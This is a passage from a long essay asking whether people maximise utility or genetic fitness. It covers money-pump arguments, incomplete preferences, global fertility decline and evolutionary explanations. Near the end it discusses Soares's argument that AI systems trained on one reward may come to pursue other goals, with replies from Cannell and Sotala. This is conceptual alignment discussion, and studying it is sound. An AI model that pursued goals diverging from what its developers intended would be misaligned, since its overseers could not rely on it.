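At each step, setting one parameter to zero or to a fixed value turns the model back into the simpler one before it. The theory can therefore explain behaviour about which expected utility makes no prediction, such as why people under time pressure stick with what they have and why close decisions are slow. The theory departs less from utility than Sotala's title suggests. The payoffs of 200 and −500 are still fixed utilities, as Sotala admits, and a person with accurate attention and a very high threshold would nearly always choose the option with the higher expected utility. Sotala also grants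 that all six steps could be seen as the workings of a utility maximiser with limited computing power, but doubts that this is the more useful way to think about people.

One reader of the post replied that a complicated model is worth having only if it predicts better than a simple one. This reader argued that microeconomics predicts a great deal by assuming that people pursue simple goals reasonably well. For example, it predicts that people buy less when a price rises, and that shortages follow when a government caps prices. Sotala conceded that utility functions can be useful as a simplified model in some situations. Another reader called the prediction about prices trivial.

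The economist Gary Becker had set out a stronger objection to the reply in 1962. Even people who chose at random would buy less of a good when its price rose, because their money would buy less of it. If shoppers with $10 each spend a random share of it on tea, averaging one half, they buy 5 units on average when tea costs $1 and 2.5 when it costs $2. Price theory can therefore be right about markets even if no one in them maximises utility. Many of these shoppers would fail Afriat's test, because it uses each person's own record of purchases, but total sales of tea would look much the same as if they were maximising utility.

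## Is someone who does not maximise utility making a mistake?

People who violate the axioms of expected utility often stand by their choices after someone points out the conflict. A philosopher who thinks they are mistaken therefore needs a reason other than the axioms themselves. The usual reason is that a money pump can leave someone with incoherent preferences worse off.

### Paying to go round in a circle

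Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic choosing between three jobs in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because in each pair the more senior post pays only a little less. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is enough to outweigh the grander title. She holds contract A, and the dean is corrupt:

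1. She pays the dean $20 to exchange A for C.
2. She pays another $20 to exchange C for B.
3. She pays another $20 to exchange B for A.

She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can begin again. The fee can be any amount below what each switch is worth to her.

Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the example in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. Gustafsson doubts they meant it to be about exploitation. They may only have wanted to show that the academic would regret whichever contract she chose, since she would always prefer one of the others. The term "money pump" dates from 1965.

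If the academic knows what the dean is planning, she can do better. Suppose the dean will make at most three offers and will stop if she refuses one. She can work backwards from the last offer. If she held B, she would pay to get A back, so accepting B would leave her with A and $60 less. She would rather refuse B, keep C and be only $20 down. She therefore pays $20 for C, which she wants more than A, and refuses B.

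This defence fails against a different series of offers, designed for people who think ahead, in *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020). In a version with the same three contracts, the dean first offers to let her keep A and stop bargaining if she pays $20. If she refuses, he will offer to exchange A for B at no charge, and if she refuses that too, A for C. She knows that she would accept C at the end, so when he offers B, she is really choosing between B and C, and she would take B. At the start, she is therefore choosing between B and A with $20 less, and she pays the $20. She could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. At each stage, the choice she would make by thinking ahead ends the bargaining, so the argument does not depend on how she would behave after making a mistake.

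She could still escape by resolving to refuse every offer and keeping to it. Gustafsson objects that when the dean finally offers C, she prefers C, taking into account everything she cares about, so refusing it would go against her own preference. If the resolution changed her preferences instead, she would have escaped by giving up the cycle, and the money-pump argument would have succeeded. This seems right for circular preferences, because the resolution helps the academic only by stopping her from acting on the preferences she is trying to defend.

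### Is there a theorem behind the argument?

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2017) presents the money pump as one case of a much more general idea, supported by a large family of "coherence theorems". These all point to the conclusion that if an agent isn't defeating its own aims, we can view it as having consistent utilities and probabilities. An agent defeats its own aims by following a dominated strategy, one that does worse than some available alternative in a way the agent cares about and no better in any other way. Writers on AI safety have used this reasoning to predict that advanced machines will behave like expected-utility maximisers, but it would apply equally to people.

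One of Yudkowsky's examples is a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. Suppose he pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one child, and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people. By switching, he could save two more lives and have $900,000 left. If no such switch is possible, his choices will be consistent with a single price per life, whether or not he has one in mind. This holds at least for options that are small compared with his budget.

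In another example, Alice has more than one aim. She starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing. No fixed exchange rate between apples and oranges fits all three trades.

These examples show that certain people could do better by being more consistent. They do not show that everyone who avoids such losses has a utility function, and none of the well-known theorems shows this either. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about trades or losses, and neither is Savage's, which derives both an agent's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences. Dutch book theorems are about guaranteed losses from bets, but they restrict how confident a person may be in various claims, not what she may prefer. The complete class theorem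 comes closest, because it connects undominated ways of acting on observations with maximising expected utility, but its proof assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Defenders of the general claim can reply that an agent without complete preferences doesn't really have preferences at all. If they make completeness part of the definition of having preferences, they can prove a theorem, but the threat of losses is then no longer a reason to accept completeness.

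Gustafsson acknowledges that continuity is a problem too. Someone might always pick the option with the smallest chance of the worst outcome, and look at the next-worst outcome only to break a tie. She satisfies the other three axioms, but no utility function fits her choices between lotteries, and nobody can trade her into a certain loss. An exploiter can only charge her a fixed fee, say a dollar, to remove a risk of the worst outcome, however small the risk. Gustafsson calls this almost a money pump, but accepts that paying might be justified if she regards that outcome as infinitely worse than the others.

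### Options that a person cannot rank

Completeness is even harder to defend. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who thought it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. In an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, a young man has to choose between caring for his mother and fighting for his country. He prefers neither, but he isn't indifferent, because an extra $10 for staying at home wouldn't settle the matter. Someone who is indifferent between two options will prefer either one if it improves slightly. Philosophers call values incommensurable when no common scale measures them both.

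We can model such a person with several utility functions. Suppose a woman judges careers by how much she would love the work and how well it pays, but has no exact exchange rate between the two. She gives love of the work a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, and pay the rest. She prefers one career to another only if it scores higher at every weight in this range.

| Career | Love | Money | Score if love has weight 0.4 | Score if love has weight 0.6 |
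|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| A-minus | 0 | 10 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

A always scores higher than A-minus, so she prefers A. B scores lower than both at one end of the range and higher than both at the other, so she cannot rank B against either. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* gives conditions under which a family of utility functions, often infinite, can represent incomplete preferences.

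Now suppose she has career A, and someone offers her B in exchange. She doesn't prefer A to B, so she may accept. Then someone offers her A-minus in exchange for B. She doesn't prefer B to A-minus, so she may accept that too. She is now back in her old career on lower pay. Unlike the academic, she could have refused either trade without going against her preferences.

She can be sure of avoiding the loss if she follows the rule of never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. Having turned down A, she may keep B but may not take A-minus. If she knows which offers are coming and her strict preferences are transitive, this rule never makes her act against a preference. Suppose the rule excluded an option that she preferred to B. The rule excludes only options worse than A, so she would prefer A to that option and therefore to B. But then she would not have given up A,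 because she gave it up only on the basis that something she could get later, in this case B, was not worse.

The academic would have to give up more for the same protection. After exchanging contract A for C, she would have to refuse B because it is worse than A, even though she prefers B to C.

Critics object that the rule makes what someone should choose now depend on what they chose before. Two people with the same preferences, both choosing between B and A-minus, may have to choose differently because one of them once turned down A. Gustafsson treats the lost opportunity as a sunk cost. The person who turned down A can no longer get it, so only her preference between B and A-minus should guide her, and she has none.

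The rule may also gradually complete her preferences. Once she has given up A for B, she acts as if she preferred B to A-minus. After enough such choices, she might behave just like someone who could rank every option. This could take a very long time, however, because turning down an option settles only how she treats options worse than that one.

Uncertainty about future offers causes more disagreement. Someone who turns down A without knowing what will come next may find that only worse jobs are left, and some critics argue that she must settle her rankings in advance to avoid this. Defenders of the rule answer that a person with complete preferences can have the same bad luck. They add that someone who has a reasonable idea of which offers are likely can take them into account from the start.

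Gustafsson has another money pump, which is meant to compel a loss from anyone with incomplete preferences. It needs two more options: A-minus-minus, which is slightly worse than A-minus, and B-minus, which is slightly worse than B. The woman cannot rank any version of A against any version of B. She holds A and knows that she will receive these offers in order, until she accepts one:

1. Pay a little to keep A and end the offers, which leaves her with A-minus.
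2. Take A-minus-minus.
3. Take B.
4. Take B-minus.

She reasons backwards from the last of the four offers. At that offer, she would choose between A and B-minus, and might pick either. If she refused B at the third offer, she might therefore end up with B-minus and could not get anything she prefers to B, so she would accept B. At the second offer, she would then choose between A-minus-minus and B, and might pick either. If she refuses to pay at the first offer, she might therefore end up with A-minus-minus and could not get anything she prefers to A-minus. So she pays and ends up with A-minus, though she could have kept A without paying by refusing all four offers.

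The argument depends on whether she can count on herself to refuse B-minus at the end. If she can, she can safely refuse everything else and has no reason to pay. Gustafsson thinks she can't, because taking B-minus at that point would not be irrational. But he grants that the argument would fail if rationality required people to follow their plans whenever they had no preference for doing otherwise. That requirement does not seem very demanding, since it would never make her choose something she likes less, and sticking to a plan is an ordinary way to break a tie. The case for completeness is therefore a good deal weaker than the case against circular preferences.

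### Certainty and unknown odds

Gustafsson's arguments for the remaining axioms, full transitivity, independence and continuity, all assume completeness, so doubts about completeness weaken those arguments too. They still apply to anyone who can rank the options in question, and perhaps it is fair to assume people can do so when the options are just chances of winning money.

One money-pump argument against violating independence uses the Allais paradox. Suppose someone would take $1 million for certain over a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, but prefers a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. She enters a draw that gives her an 11 per cent chance of choosing between the certain million and the 10-in-11 gamble. She foresees that she would take the million, so the draw is worth an 11 per cent chance of $1 million to her. She would rather have a 10 per cent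 chance of $5 million, which she can get by committing to the gamble before the draw. She will pay a small fee to commit, although she could choose the gamble later for free. Paying is sensible given her preferences, so any fault lies in the preferences themselves.

*Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) makes a similar argument about people who dislike unknown odds. It uses Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, in which one urn contains equal numbers of red and black balls and a second contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. Some people would rather bet on the first urn than the second, whether they are betting on red or on black. No probabilities fit these preferences, because red and black cannot both have a less than even chance of being drawn from the second urn.

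Suppose someone draws a ball from each urn and is about to tell her whether the colours match. If they match, a bet on red pays in the same cases for either urn, so she will no longer prefer the known urn. If they differ, a bet on red from the unknown urn pays when the ball from the known urn is black, so she will again have no preference if she has no favourite colour. She still prefers the known urn now, even though she knows she will lose that preference whatever she is told.

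Elga and Gustafsson prove that she will face a foreseeable change of this kind even if she does favour one colour, and they argue that this change exposes her to a money pump. They assume for the proof that her preferences are complete and transitive, and that she ignores possibilities once she has ruled them out. Unlike earlier arguments of this type, the proof does not rely on the assumption that she would trust herself to choose well after a mistake.

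Real people may not satisfy the first part of that assumption. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports that incomplete and intransitive preferences appeared together in its data on choices under uncertainty. Most theories drop either completeness or transitivity and keep the other. Nobody has yet tested a standard model of choice under uncertainty that drops both.

*On money pumps* (Cubitt and Sugden, 2001) formally defines invulnerability to money pumps and shows that behaviour can meet the definition without satisfying any of the standard consistency assumptions. Refusing every trade would be an easy way to stay safe, but the result also holds for behaviour that meets a further requirement, which they call maximal opportunism. The result is about behaviour, so it leaves open Gustafsson's objection that some people stay safe only by overriding their preferences. But it does mean that being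 safe from money pumps doesn't show that someone has a utility function.

### Why few people lose money this way

Economists can calculate how much money a trader could in principle extract from a shopper whose choices are inconsistent. In an example from *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026), a shopper buys basket A for 11 units of money when basket B costs 8. At different prices, she buys B for 9 when A costs 7. A trader could buy A for 7 and sell it to her for 11, and buy B for 8 and sell it to her for 9. The trader's total profit would be 5, a quarter of the 20 she spent.

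To collect this profit, the trader would have to know her tastes, wait for both sets of prices, and hope that her tastes didn't change in the meantime. People also notice when they are losing. Gustafsson cites a finding by Arkes and colleagues (2016) that people do not let anyone pump money out of them continuously. He thinks this supports the money-pump argument, since people who revise their preferences to stop the losses have learned its lesson. But not everyone who stops has revised her preferences. An academic who walks out of the dean's office after one round may have worked out how she ranks the three jobs, or she may just have decided never to pay the dean again, in which case her preferences are as circular as before.

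The pressure to become coherent is also weaker than the money-pump stories suggest, because there are easier ways to exploit people. A fraudster can lie, an employer can take advantage of someone who has no other work, and a professional investor can profit from knowing more than an amateur. These methods work even on people who maximise expected utility. Learning about investment scams might protect someone's savings better than checking her preferences for cycles.

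Coherence also has drawbacks, because avoiding inconsistencies can mean giving up rules of thumb that make complex decisions manageable. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which risks circular preferences, yet the companies survive in competitive markets. Many non-human animals seem to come closer than people do to satisfying the axioms, possibly because people make finer distinctions between options, which leaves more room for conflict.

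Losses should therefore make people more coherent mainly when they are frequent and easy to notice and avoid, as when a trader deals in the same few goods every day. They can have much less effect on decisions that a person makes only once or twice. Someone deciding whether to have another child gets little practice, and nobody offers to reverse the decision for a fee.

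## Does humanity have as many children as it could?

In 1950, women around the world were having about five children each. They now have a little over two, and two-thirds of people live in countries where the average is below two, according to *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026). These averages are total fertility rates, which measure how many children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at a given year's birth rate for each age group.

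Women can have many more children than this. The usual benchmark is the Hutterites, a Christian sect that farms communally in North America. They had the highest fertility that demographers have reliably measured in a whole population. Joseph Eaton and Albert Mayer reported in 1953 that Hutterite women past childbearing age had borne an average of more than ten children. Most of the children survived, and the sect grew from 443 people in 1880 to 8,542 in 1950 with hardly any converts.

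By that standard, humanity has about a fifth of the children it could have, but the standard is too high for judging whether humanity maximises life experience. If everyone alive today had a family of that size, and their children did the same, there would be about 200 billion grandchildren, and nobody knows how to feed so many. A maximiser would have far fewer children than that. A better test is whether somewhat more births than people now choose would increase total life experience. Poverty does not seem to prevent those extra births. Singapore is one of the richest countries in Asia, and its government pays people to marry and have children, but its fertility rate still fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in the decade to 2025, according to Aris (2026), *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

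### Is the world already below replacement?

A population replaces itself if each woman has, on average, one daughter who survives to childbearing age. The Washington Examiner's *The world's birthrate may already be below replacement level* quotes the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde's calculation for Britain. British mothers have 1.06 boys for every girl, so a woman needs 2.06 children to have one girl on average. About 98 per cent of girls live long enough to have children, so replacement fertility is 2.06 / 0.98, or about 2.1.

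More girls die young in poorer countries, which raises the number of births per woman needed to replace the population. Fernández-Villaverde puts that number at 2.21 for the whole world. If the world had Britain's ratio of boys to girls at birth, this would mean about 93 per cent of girls survive to childbearing age. The American Academy of Actuaries gives a higher world figure of around 2.3.

World fertility is now so close to these thresholds that nobody can be sure whether it is above or below them. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) lists three current estimates: 2.2 from the Population Reference Bureau, 2.25 from the United Nations and 2.29 from the US Census Bureau. All three are above 2.1, two are slightly above 2.21, and none is above 2.3.

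Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) conclude in *Terra Incognita* that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility, which they say has never happened before, even during wars or pandemics. Their forecast differs a good deal from the UN Population Division's in *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024).

| | UN Population Division | Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement fertility | 2.1 | about 2.2 |
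| World fertility falls below replacement | around 2050 | about now |
| Population peaks | mid-2080s | around 2056 |
| Size at the peak | 10.3 billion | about 9 billion |

Part of the evidence for the earlier peak comes from birth registers. Aris reports that 37 countries with recent data had about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 per cent. The UN estimated 705,000 births in Colombia in a year when the national statistical agency counted 510,000.

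These shortfalls are large for the countries concerned but small for the world, where about 130 million babies are born each year. Removing 1.65 million births lowers the UN's global fertility rate only from 2.25 to about 2.22 births per woman, almost exactly at replacement. The world would be clearly below replacement only if the UN were also overcounting births in other countries, including some in Africa where registers are poor. That is quite possible, but harder to check. The 2024 projections are still the UN's latest, and the next are due in mid-2027, according to Engelman (2026), in *Demographic and Contraceptive Research Technology and Education to Support Sustainable Population Dynamics*. The UN has already become much more confident that world population will peak this century, which it now gives an 80 per cent probability, compared with about 30 per cent a decade earlier.

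### Why fertility is falling almost everywhere

To find out what drives the decline, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a single-factor model to data from 236 countries since 1950. A model of this kind splits each country's fertility into a part that follows the world and a part of its own:

fertility of country i in year t = λᵢ × Fₜ + country i's own part.

Fₜ is a single curve for the whole world, and λᵢ measures how strongly country i follows it. The world curve peaked in 1978. Fertility is falling today mostly because of the countries' own trends, of which 219 point downwards and none is levelling off. The fall has been steepest in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Think* (Pielke, 2025) summarises a talk in which Fernández-Villaverde gives fertility rates of 1.06 for Colombia, 1.44 for Iran and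 1.48 for Turkey, all lower than that of the United States.

The 219 countries are unlikely to all have unrelated reasons for having fewer children. The model could miss a shared cause because it treats a change as common only if it affects countries at the same time. A single cause that reached Italy decades before Colombia would tend to show up in their separate trends.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick propose a cause of this sort, which they call modernity itself. They argue that in societies built around large organisations and formal credentials, people give up a lot to have a third child and little to remain childless. Women's position outside the home has also changed more than men's position inside it. They reached this idea partly by eliminating other explanations. They think smartphones sped up the decline more than they caused it, and higher house prices make renters poorer but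 owners richer. They found changes in preferences and social norms harder to rule out. They present modernity as a conjecture, which is hard to test because almost every country has become more modern over the same period.

They add that small changes in behaviour can change the average a lot because women can only have a whole number of children. Suppose that of 100 women, 10 have no children, 20 have one, 50 have two and 20 have three, an average of 1.8. If half the women each had one child fewer, the numbers might become 25, 25, 45 and 5. The average would then be 1.3, although two would still be the most common number of children.

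Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), a blog post about the paper, suggests that birth control explains the 1978 peak, with a delay because many women could not easily get it at first. Birth control helps to explain how people came to have small families, but not why they wanted them, for which economists have several models. Its use still counts against the claim that humanity maximises births, because an easy way to avoid having children would not tempt anyone whose only aim was to have them.

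### How quickly a population shrinks

Suppose fertility settles at 1.4 children per woman where replacement is 2.1. Each generation is then two-thirds the size of the one before, since 1.4 / 2.1 = 2/3. A generation of 1,000 people has 667 children, 444 grandchildren and 296 great-grandchildren, so by the third generation on, numbers are down to about 30 per cent. If this continued indefinitely, all the later generations together would come to

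1,000 × (2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + …) = 2,000 people.

A population at replacement fertility produces that many in two generations. Longer lives would make up the difference only if life expectancy rose from 80 years to 120, then 180, then 270.

Fertility might recover before then, but past recoveries have been weak. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) examines 55 countries and territories whose fertility had dropped below 1.5 by 2006. In 40 of them, fertility later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest level, but in 32 of those 40 it has since fallen back below 1.5.

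Much of the temporary rise came from changes in when women had children. When women put off having children, annual births fall even if the women eventually have just as many, and annual births recover once the delay stops growing. Geruso and Spears avoid this problem by using the average number of children that women born in the same year have had by the end of their childbearing years. Where this lifetime average has fallen to a low level, it has not gone back up. More women are having no children, and mothers are having fewer children each. Payments to parents can raise a year's births considerably without much effect on the lifetime average, perhaps because some couples have the same number of children, only sooner.

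Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also expect at most a small rebound in fertility unless society changes greatly. Their rough guesses are 1 child per woman for East Asia, 1.2 for Latin America and perhaps 1.5 for northern Europe, and they expect only very religious societies to stay near 1.8.

### More people than ever

So far, however, the amount of human life has not fallen, and the total alone gives no reason to think that humanity has lost interest in it. World population has grown from about 2.5 billion in 1950 to 8.3 billion, and life expectancy at birth has risen from 46.4 years to 73.8, according to UN figures in Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026). Women have fewer children on average, but there are many more women. About 90 million babies were born in 1950, and at that year's death rates they could expect to live about 4.2 billion years in total. The roughly 130 million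 born this year can expect about 9.6 billion.

Much of the population growth still to come will result from earlier births. A country where families were recently large has many young women, so births can exceed deaths for decades even if each woman has only enough children to replace herself. Demographers call this momentum. The UN Population Division expects it to account for 79 per cent of growth up to 2054, or about 1.4 billion people.

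A rising population is also weaker evidence of maximisation than it seems. People have always tried to keep themselves and their children alive, and medicine, sanitation and better harvests have helped far more of them survive. That alone would have raised the population a great deal, whatever size of family people wanted. Maximisers would differ from people who merely want to survive and raise a few healthy children by having more children when they could afford them. In rich countries, fertility has mostly stayed below replacement since the 1970s.

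### Could fewer births now mean more lives later?

A maximiser might still limit births now for the sake of the distant future. If each person lives 80 years, a population of 10 billion lasting 1,000 years makes 125 billion lives, while a population of 2 billion lasting 10,000 years makes 250 billion. If a large population were likely to ruin its farmland or climate, having fewer children today could lead to more life in total.

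This only works if the decline stops. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) shows that the lasting size of the world population would depend on when fertility began to return to replacement. With 1.4 children per woman, a delay of three generations would permanently leave the population at about 30 per cent of its former size, unless fertility later rose above replacement. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* points out that even the UN's projection, with its late peak, leads to extinction if its fertility rate for 2100 continues indefinitely. Nobody has planned a recovery, and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick argue that nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1.

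It is also doubtful that a small population would last longer. Spears and Geruso (2023) argue in *With a Whimper* that it would be more vulnerable to extinction, because a disaster that a large population could survive might wipe out a small one. They also think that a flourishing far future depends on sustaining a complex global economy over the next few centuries. But a larger population may cause some of these disasters, for instance by burning more fuel. Nobody can say with confidence which population size would produce the most lives, so the reply cannot be rejected on arithmetic alone. But it explains people's behaviour poorly. It implies that a couple in Seoul who stop at one child do so to increase the number of people alive thousands of years from now. Their government isn't following this strategy either, since it is trying to persuade couples to have more children.

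### Do small families leave more descendants?

In the 1940s the ornithologist David Lack argued that birds tend to lay the number of eggs that leaves them with the most surviving young, which can be fewer than they are able to lay. Human parents face a similar trade-off. A couple with two children who each raise four will have more grandchildren than a couple with six children who each raise one. A small family might therefore maximise inclusive genetic fitness.

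Some families in the past did face this trade-off. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* uses church registers to follow three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, before modern medicine or contraception. Among landless families, each additional birth added less to a mother's number of descendants, because a smaller share of her children survived and had children themselves. Landowning families had no such diminishing return. Their children were also less likely to survive when there were more of them, but the survivors had larger families.

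Modern economies could make the trade-off sharper. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, a review of the evidence, notes that children no longer help to produce the family's food, relatives are less available to look after them, and a good job requires years of schooling. Parents who divide their money among many children might leave each one at a disadvantage. But parents with four children would still have more grandchildren than parents with two, unless the disadvantage were so severe that each of the four had only half as many children as each of the two.

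Kaplan, Lancaster and two co-authors tested whether small families maximise descendants in *Does Observed Fertility Maximize Fitness among New Mexican Men?* (1995). Between 1990 and 1993 they interviewed a representative sample of 7,107 men in Albuquerque about their parents, siblings, children and grandchildren. The number of grandchildren rose with the number of children and was highest among men with the most children. If small families maximised descendants, it would have peaked among men with only a few children. Children from large families had less education and lower incomes, but this did not reduce their own fertility by nearly enough to offset their greater numbers.

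In a later review, Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) proposed an explanation. In earlier societies, people with more resources generally raised more children, so a tendency to invest in one's own skills and those of one's children also raised fitness. Education now raises wages so much that the same tendency leads people to delay having children and have few of them. Greater wealth no longer goes with larger families, and people accumulate and consume more wealth, and have fewer children, than would maximise their fitness.

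An advantage in wealth might take several generations to increase the number of descendants, so counting only as far as grandchildren could miss its effect. In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness in a modern post-industrial society*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) used Swedish records that link people to their parents to trace the children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren of 14,000 people born in Uppsala between 1915 and 1929. Descendants of people with small families did better at school, were more likely to go to university and earned more. These benefits lasted through the generations and were greatest in families that were already well off. But the smaller families did not have more descendants in any generation. The number of children someone in the first generation had strongly predicted how many descendants followed.

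Both studies compare people who chose different family sizes, so other differences between those people could explain some of the pattern. Parents who wanted many children may have passed on that desire or their good health. These differences seem unlikely to hide a big enough benefit of small families to change the conclusion, because each child in a small family would need to have had far more children than the records show.

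Some theorists, among them James Boone and Karen Kessler, have suggested that wealth and status help a family line last, because rich families survive rare disasters in which poor ones die out. The Swedish data cover four peaceful generations, so they cannot rule this out. But the disasters would have to be severe to make up for having fewer children. Suppose one family line has 2.5 children per couple and another has 1.5. If they began at the same size, the first is almost eight times as large after four generations. A disaster would have to kill 87 per cent of the larger line, and nobody in the smaller one, just to make them equal.

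Helping relatives also counts towards inclusive fitness, but it does not make up for the children people don't have either. A person shares about half their genes with a child and about a quarter with a niece or nephew, so a woman who gives up one child to help her sister would have to enable her sister to raise two extra children to pass on as many genes. When average families shrink to one or two children, there are too few extra nieces and nephews for this to be common.

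### People who follow old desires

In 1986 the demographer Daniel Vining called the relationship between social success and family size the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, which studies human behaviour as a product of natural selection. In many traditional societies, richer and more powerful men had more wives and more surviving children. Vining pointed out that in modern societies the people with the most resources often had the fewest children. If people were trying to maximise fitness, the rich should have raised larger families, as Lack's birds raise more young when food is plentiful.

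Later evidence complicates this picture. Nettle and Pollet (2008), in *Natural Selection on Male Wealth in Humans*, found that British men with higher incomes had more children, mainly because poorer men were more likely to have none. Women showed the opposite pattern. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect that better-off and more educated people will generally have more children than others in their own countries. But these groups mostly have two children or fewer, though they could afford more. The relationship that troubled Vining may be reversing, but the larger problem of why rich people have so few children remains.

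Many evolutionary researchers now accept a solution from the psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who described people as "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness maximisers. Natural selection favoured desires and habits such as a taste for sugar, sexual desire, affection for small children and a concern for status because they led our ancestors to leave more descendants than their rivals. People act on these desires whether or not doing so still leads to more descendants. Someone eats a third doughnut because she likes sugar, which was scarce and valuable for most of human history, and not because she has misjudged its effect on her reproductive prospects.

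Contraception is the clearest test because it separates sex from reproduction. People trying to maximise fitness would have little use for it except to time births well, whereas people who act on sexual desire and affection for children will welcome it and perhaps have two children. Daniel Pérusse found that higher-status men in Quebec did not have more children than other men, but reported enough sexual activity that they probably would have had more without contraception. This finding relies on men's own accounts of their sex lives, which may be exaggerated, but it is what Tooby and Cosmides's view predicts.

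The idea can be too convenient, because a theorist could explain any behaviour by inventing an ancient desire to suit it. Other theories also treat small families as bad for fitness. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* compares the idea with several of these, including the theory that parents invest too heavily in skills. The theories differ on what first caused fertility to fall, but they all imply that people who have small families are not maximising their fitness. None of them implies that people lack a utility function, since a consistent ranking need not favour more descendants.

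### Soares and the replies

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, drew on the same distinction in the forum post *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). Soares asks readers to imagine an offer to replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that does more for their fitness. Most people would refuse without calculating the effect on their descendants. In a harsher version, someone offers to kill you and use your atoms to build a being that spreads your genes as efficiently as possible. Nearly everyone would find this horrible, although a fitness maximiser would consider it about the best offer imaginable.

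Soares applies this example to AI training. Natural selection favoured only the spread of genes, but it produced creatures who care about art, friendship and food as well as children. Developers who reward an AI for one thing could likewise end up with a system that cares about other things. Soares also makes the stronger claim that if an AI valued what is good only in the way that people value fitness, the future would not go particularly well. As people gain more control over the world, they find ways to get what they enjoy without having more children, and a powerful AI might find ways to get what it wanted without doing much good.

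The fertility record shows that selecting for a result does not guarantee a creature that aims at it. It is weaker evidence that the same holds for AI, because that depends on how similar training is to natural selection. Developers can examine a system's behaviour and change what they reward, whereas no one made such corrections to natural selection when people began to use contraception.

People clearly value children, but not in the way that a fitness maximiser would. One reply to Soares is that plenty of people do plan their lives around children, and some couples go through years of painful fertility treatment. But these couples usually stop after one or two children, and many people who cannot have their own adopt a child with none of their genes and love it just as much. Donating sperm is one of the easiest ways for a healthy man to have more genetic descendants, yet clinics often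 struggle to recruit enough donors. In 2023 a Dutch court barred a sperm donor from making further donations after finding that he had fathered at least 550 children, but hardly anybody does this.

Another reply is that the environment changed too quickly. The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, only two or three generations ago, and natural selection could not have adjusted human desires in that time. This is true and explains well why people behave as they do, but it implies that they do not maximise fitness. A person who aimed at having more descendants could learn what the pill does and decide not to take it, without waiting for natural selection. The reply does support a weaker claim, that our ancestors' desires led them to behave roughly as fitness maximisers would have done in the conditions of the time.

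Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment*, objects that humans are an enormous success by the standard of natural selection. There are more than eight billion of us, and few other large animals come close. Cannell therefore sees human evolution as a hopeful example for AI, since a process that selected for fitness produced creatures who score very highly on it. The population figures support this so far. But a large population does not show that anyone was aiming for one. Chickens, for example, outnumber people by about three to one because people raise them for food. And the richest and most technologically advanced societies now tend to have fertility below replacement, which is the trend that worries Soares.

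*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (Sotala, 2023) argues that natural selection favours particular traits in particular surroundings, such as an eagerness to care for infants, and that fitness is only a measure of how strongly it does so. On this view, people who love their children and use contraception have not departed from any goal that evolution gave them. This is a fair correction to the way people often describe evolution, but the conclusion about human behaviour still holds, because creatures with such traits would still not be fitness maximisers.

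Selection is also still acting on family size. If a wish for large families passes from parents to children, through genes or upbringing, the people who have it will become more common. Suppose 1 per cent of a population has four children per couple, everyone else has 1.5, and all the children copy their parents. Within five generations the large families will be in the majority. But if half of their children adopt the habits of everyone else, each couple has only two children who stay in the group, and it never grows. The Hutterites kept most of their children and grew nineteenfold in 70 years, but their families have also been getting smaller since 1950.

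## Can parents who choose small families be maximising utility?

Parents who have one child when they could afford four may still be maximising utility if they also care about things such as money, free time, careers and how well each child does.

In *An Economic Analysis of Fertility*, Becker (1960) proposed that the theory of demand for goods like houses and cars could be useful for studying family size, because children also cost a lot and give satisfaction for years. He knew the comparison might seem immoral, and said it implied nothing about the moral worth of children. In this framework, a couple's tastes determine how much utility they get from children compared with other things, and their income and the cost of children determine what they can have. Tastes might be shaped by religion or age, but Becker did not try to explain them.

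Parents also choose how much to spend on each child. Becker called this the "quality" of children, but did not mean that children who cost more are better people. He expected richer parents to spend much more on each child and have slightly more children, just as richer people tend to buy better cars but only slightly more of them. Estimates from the 1950s implied that 10 per cent more income raised spending on cars by about 20 per cent but the number of cars by only 3 per cent.

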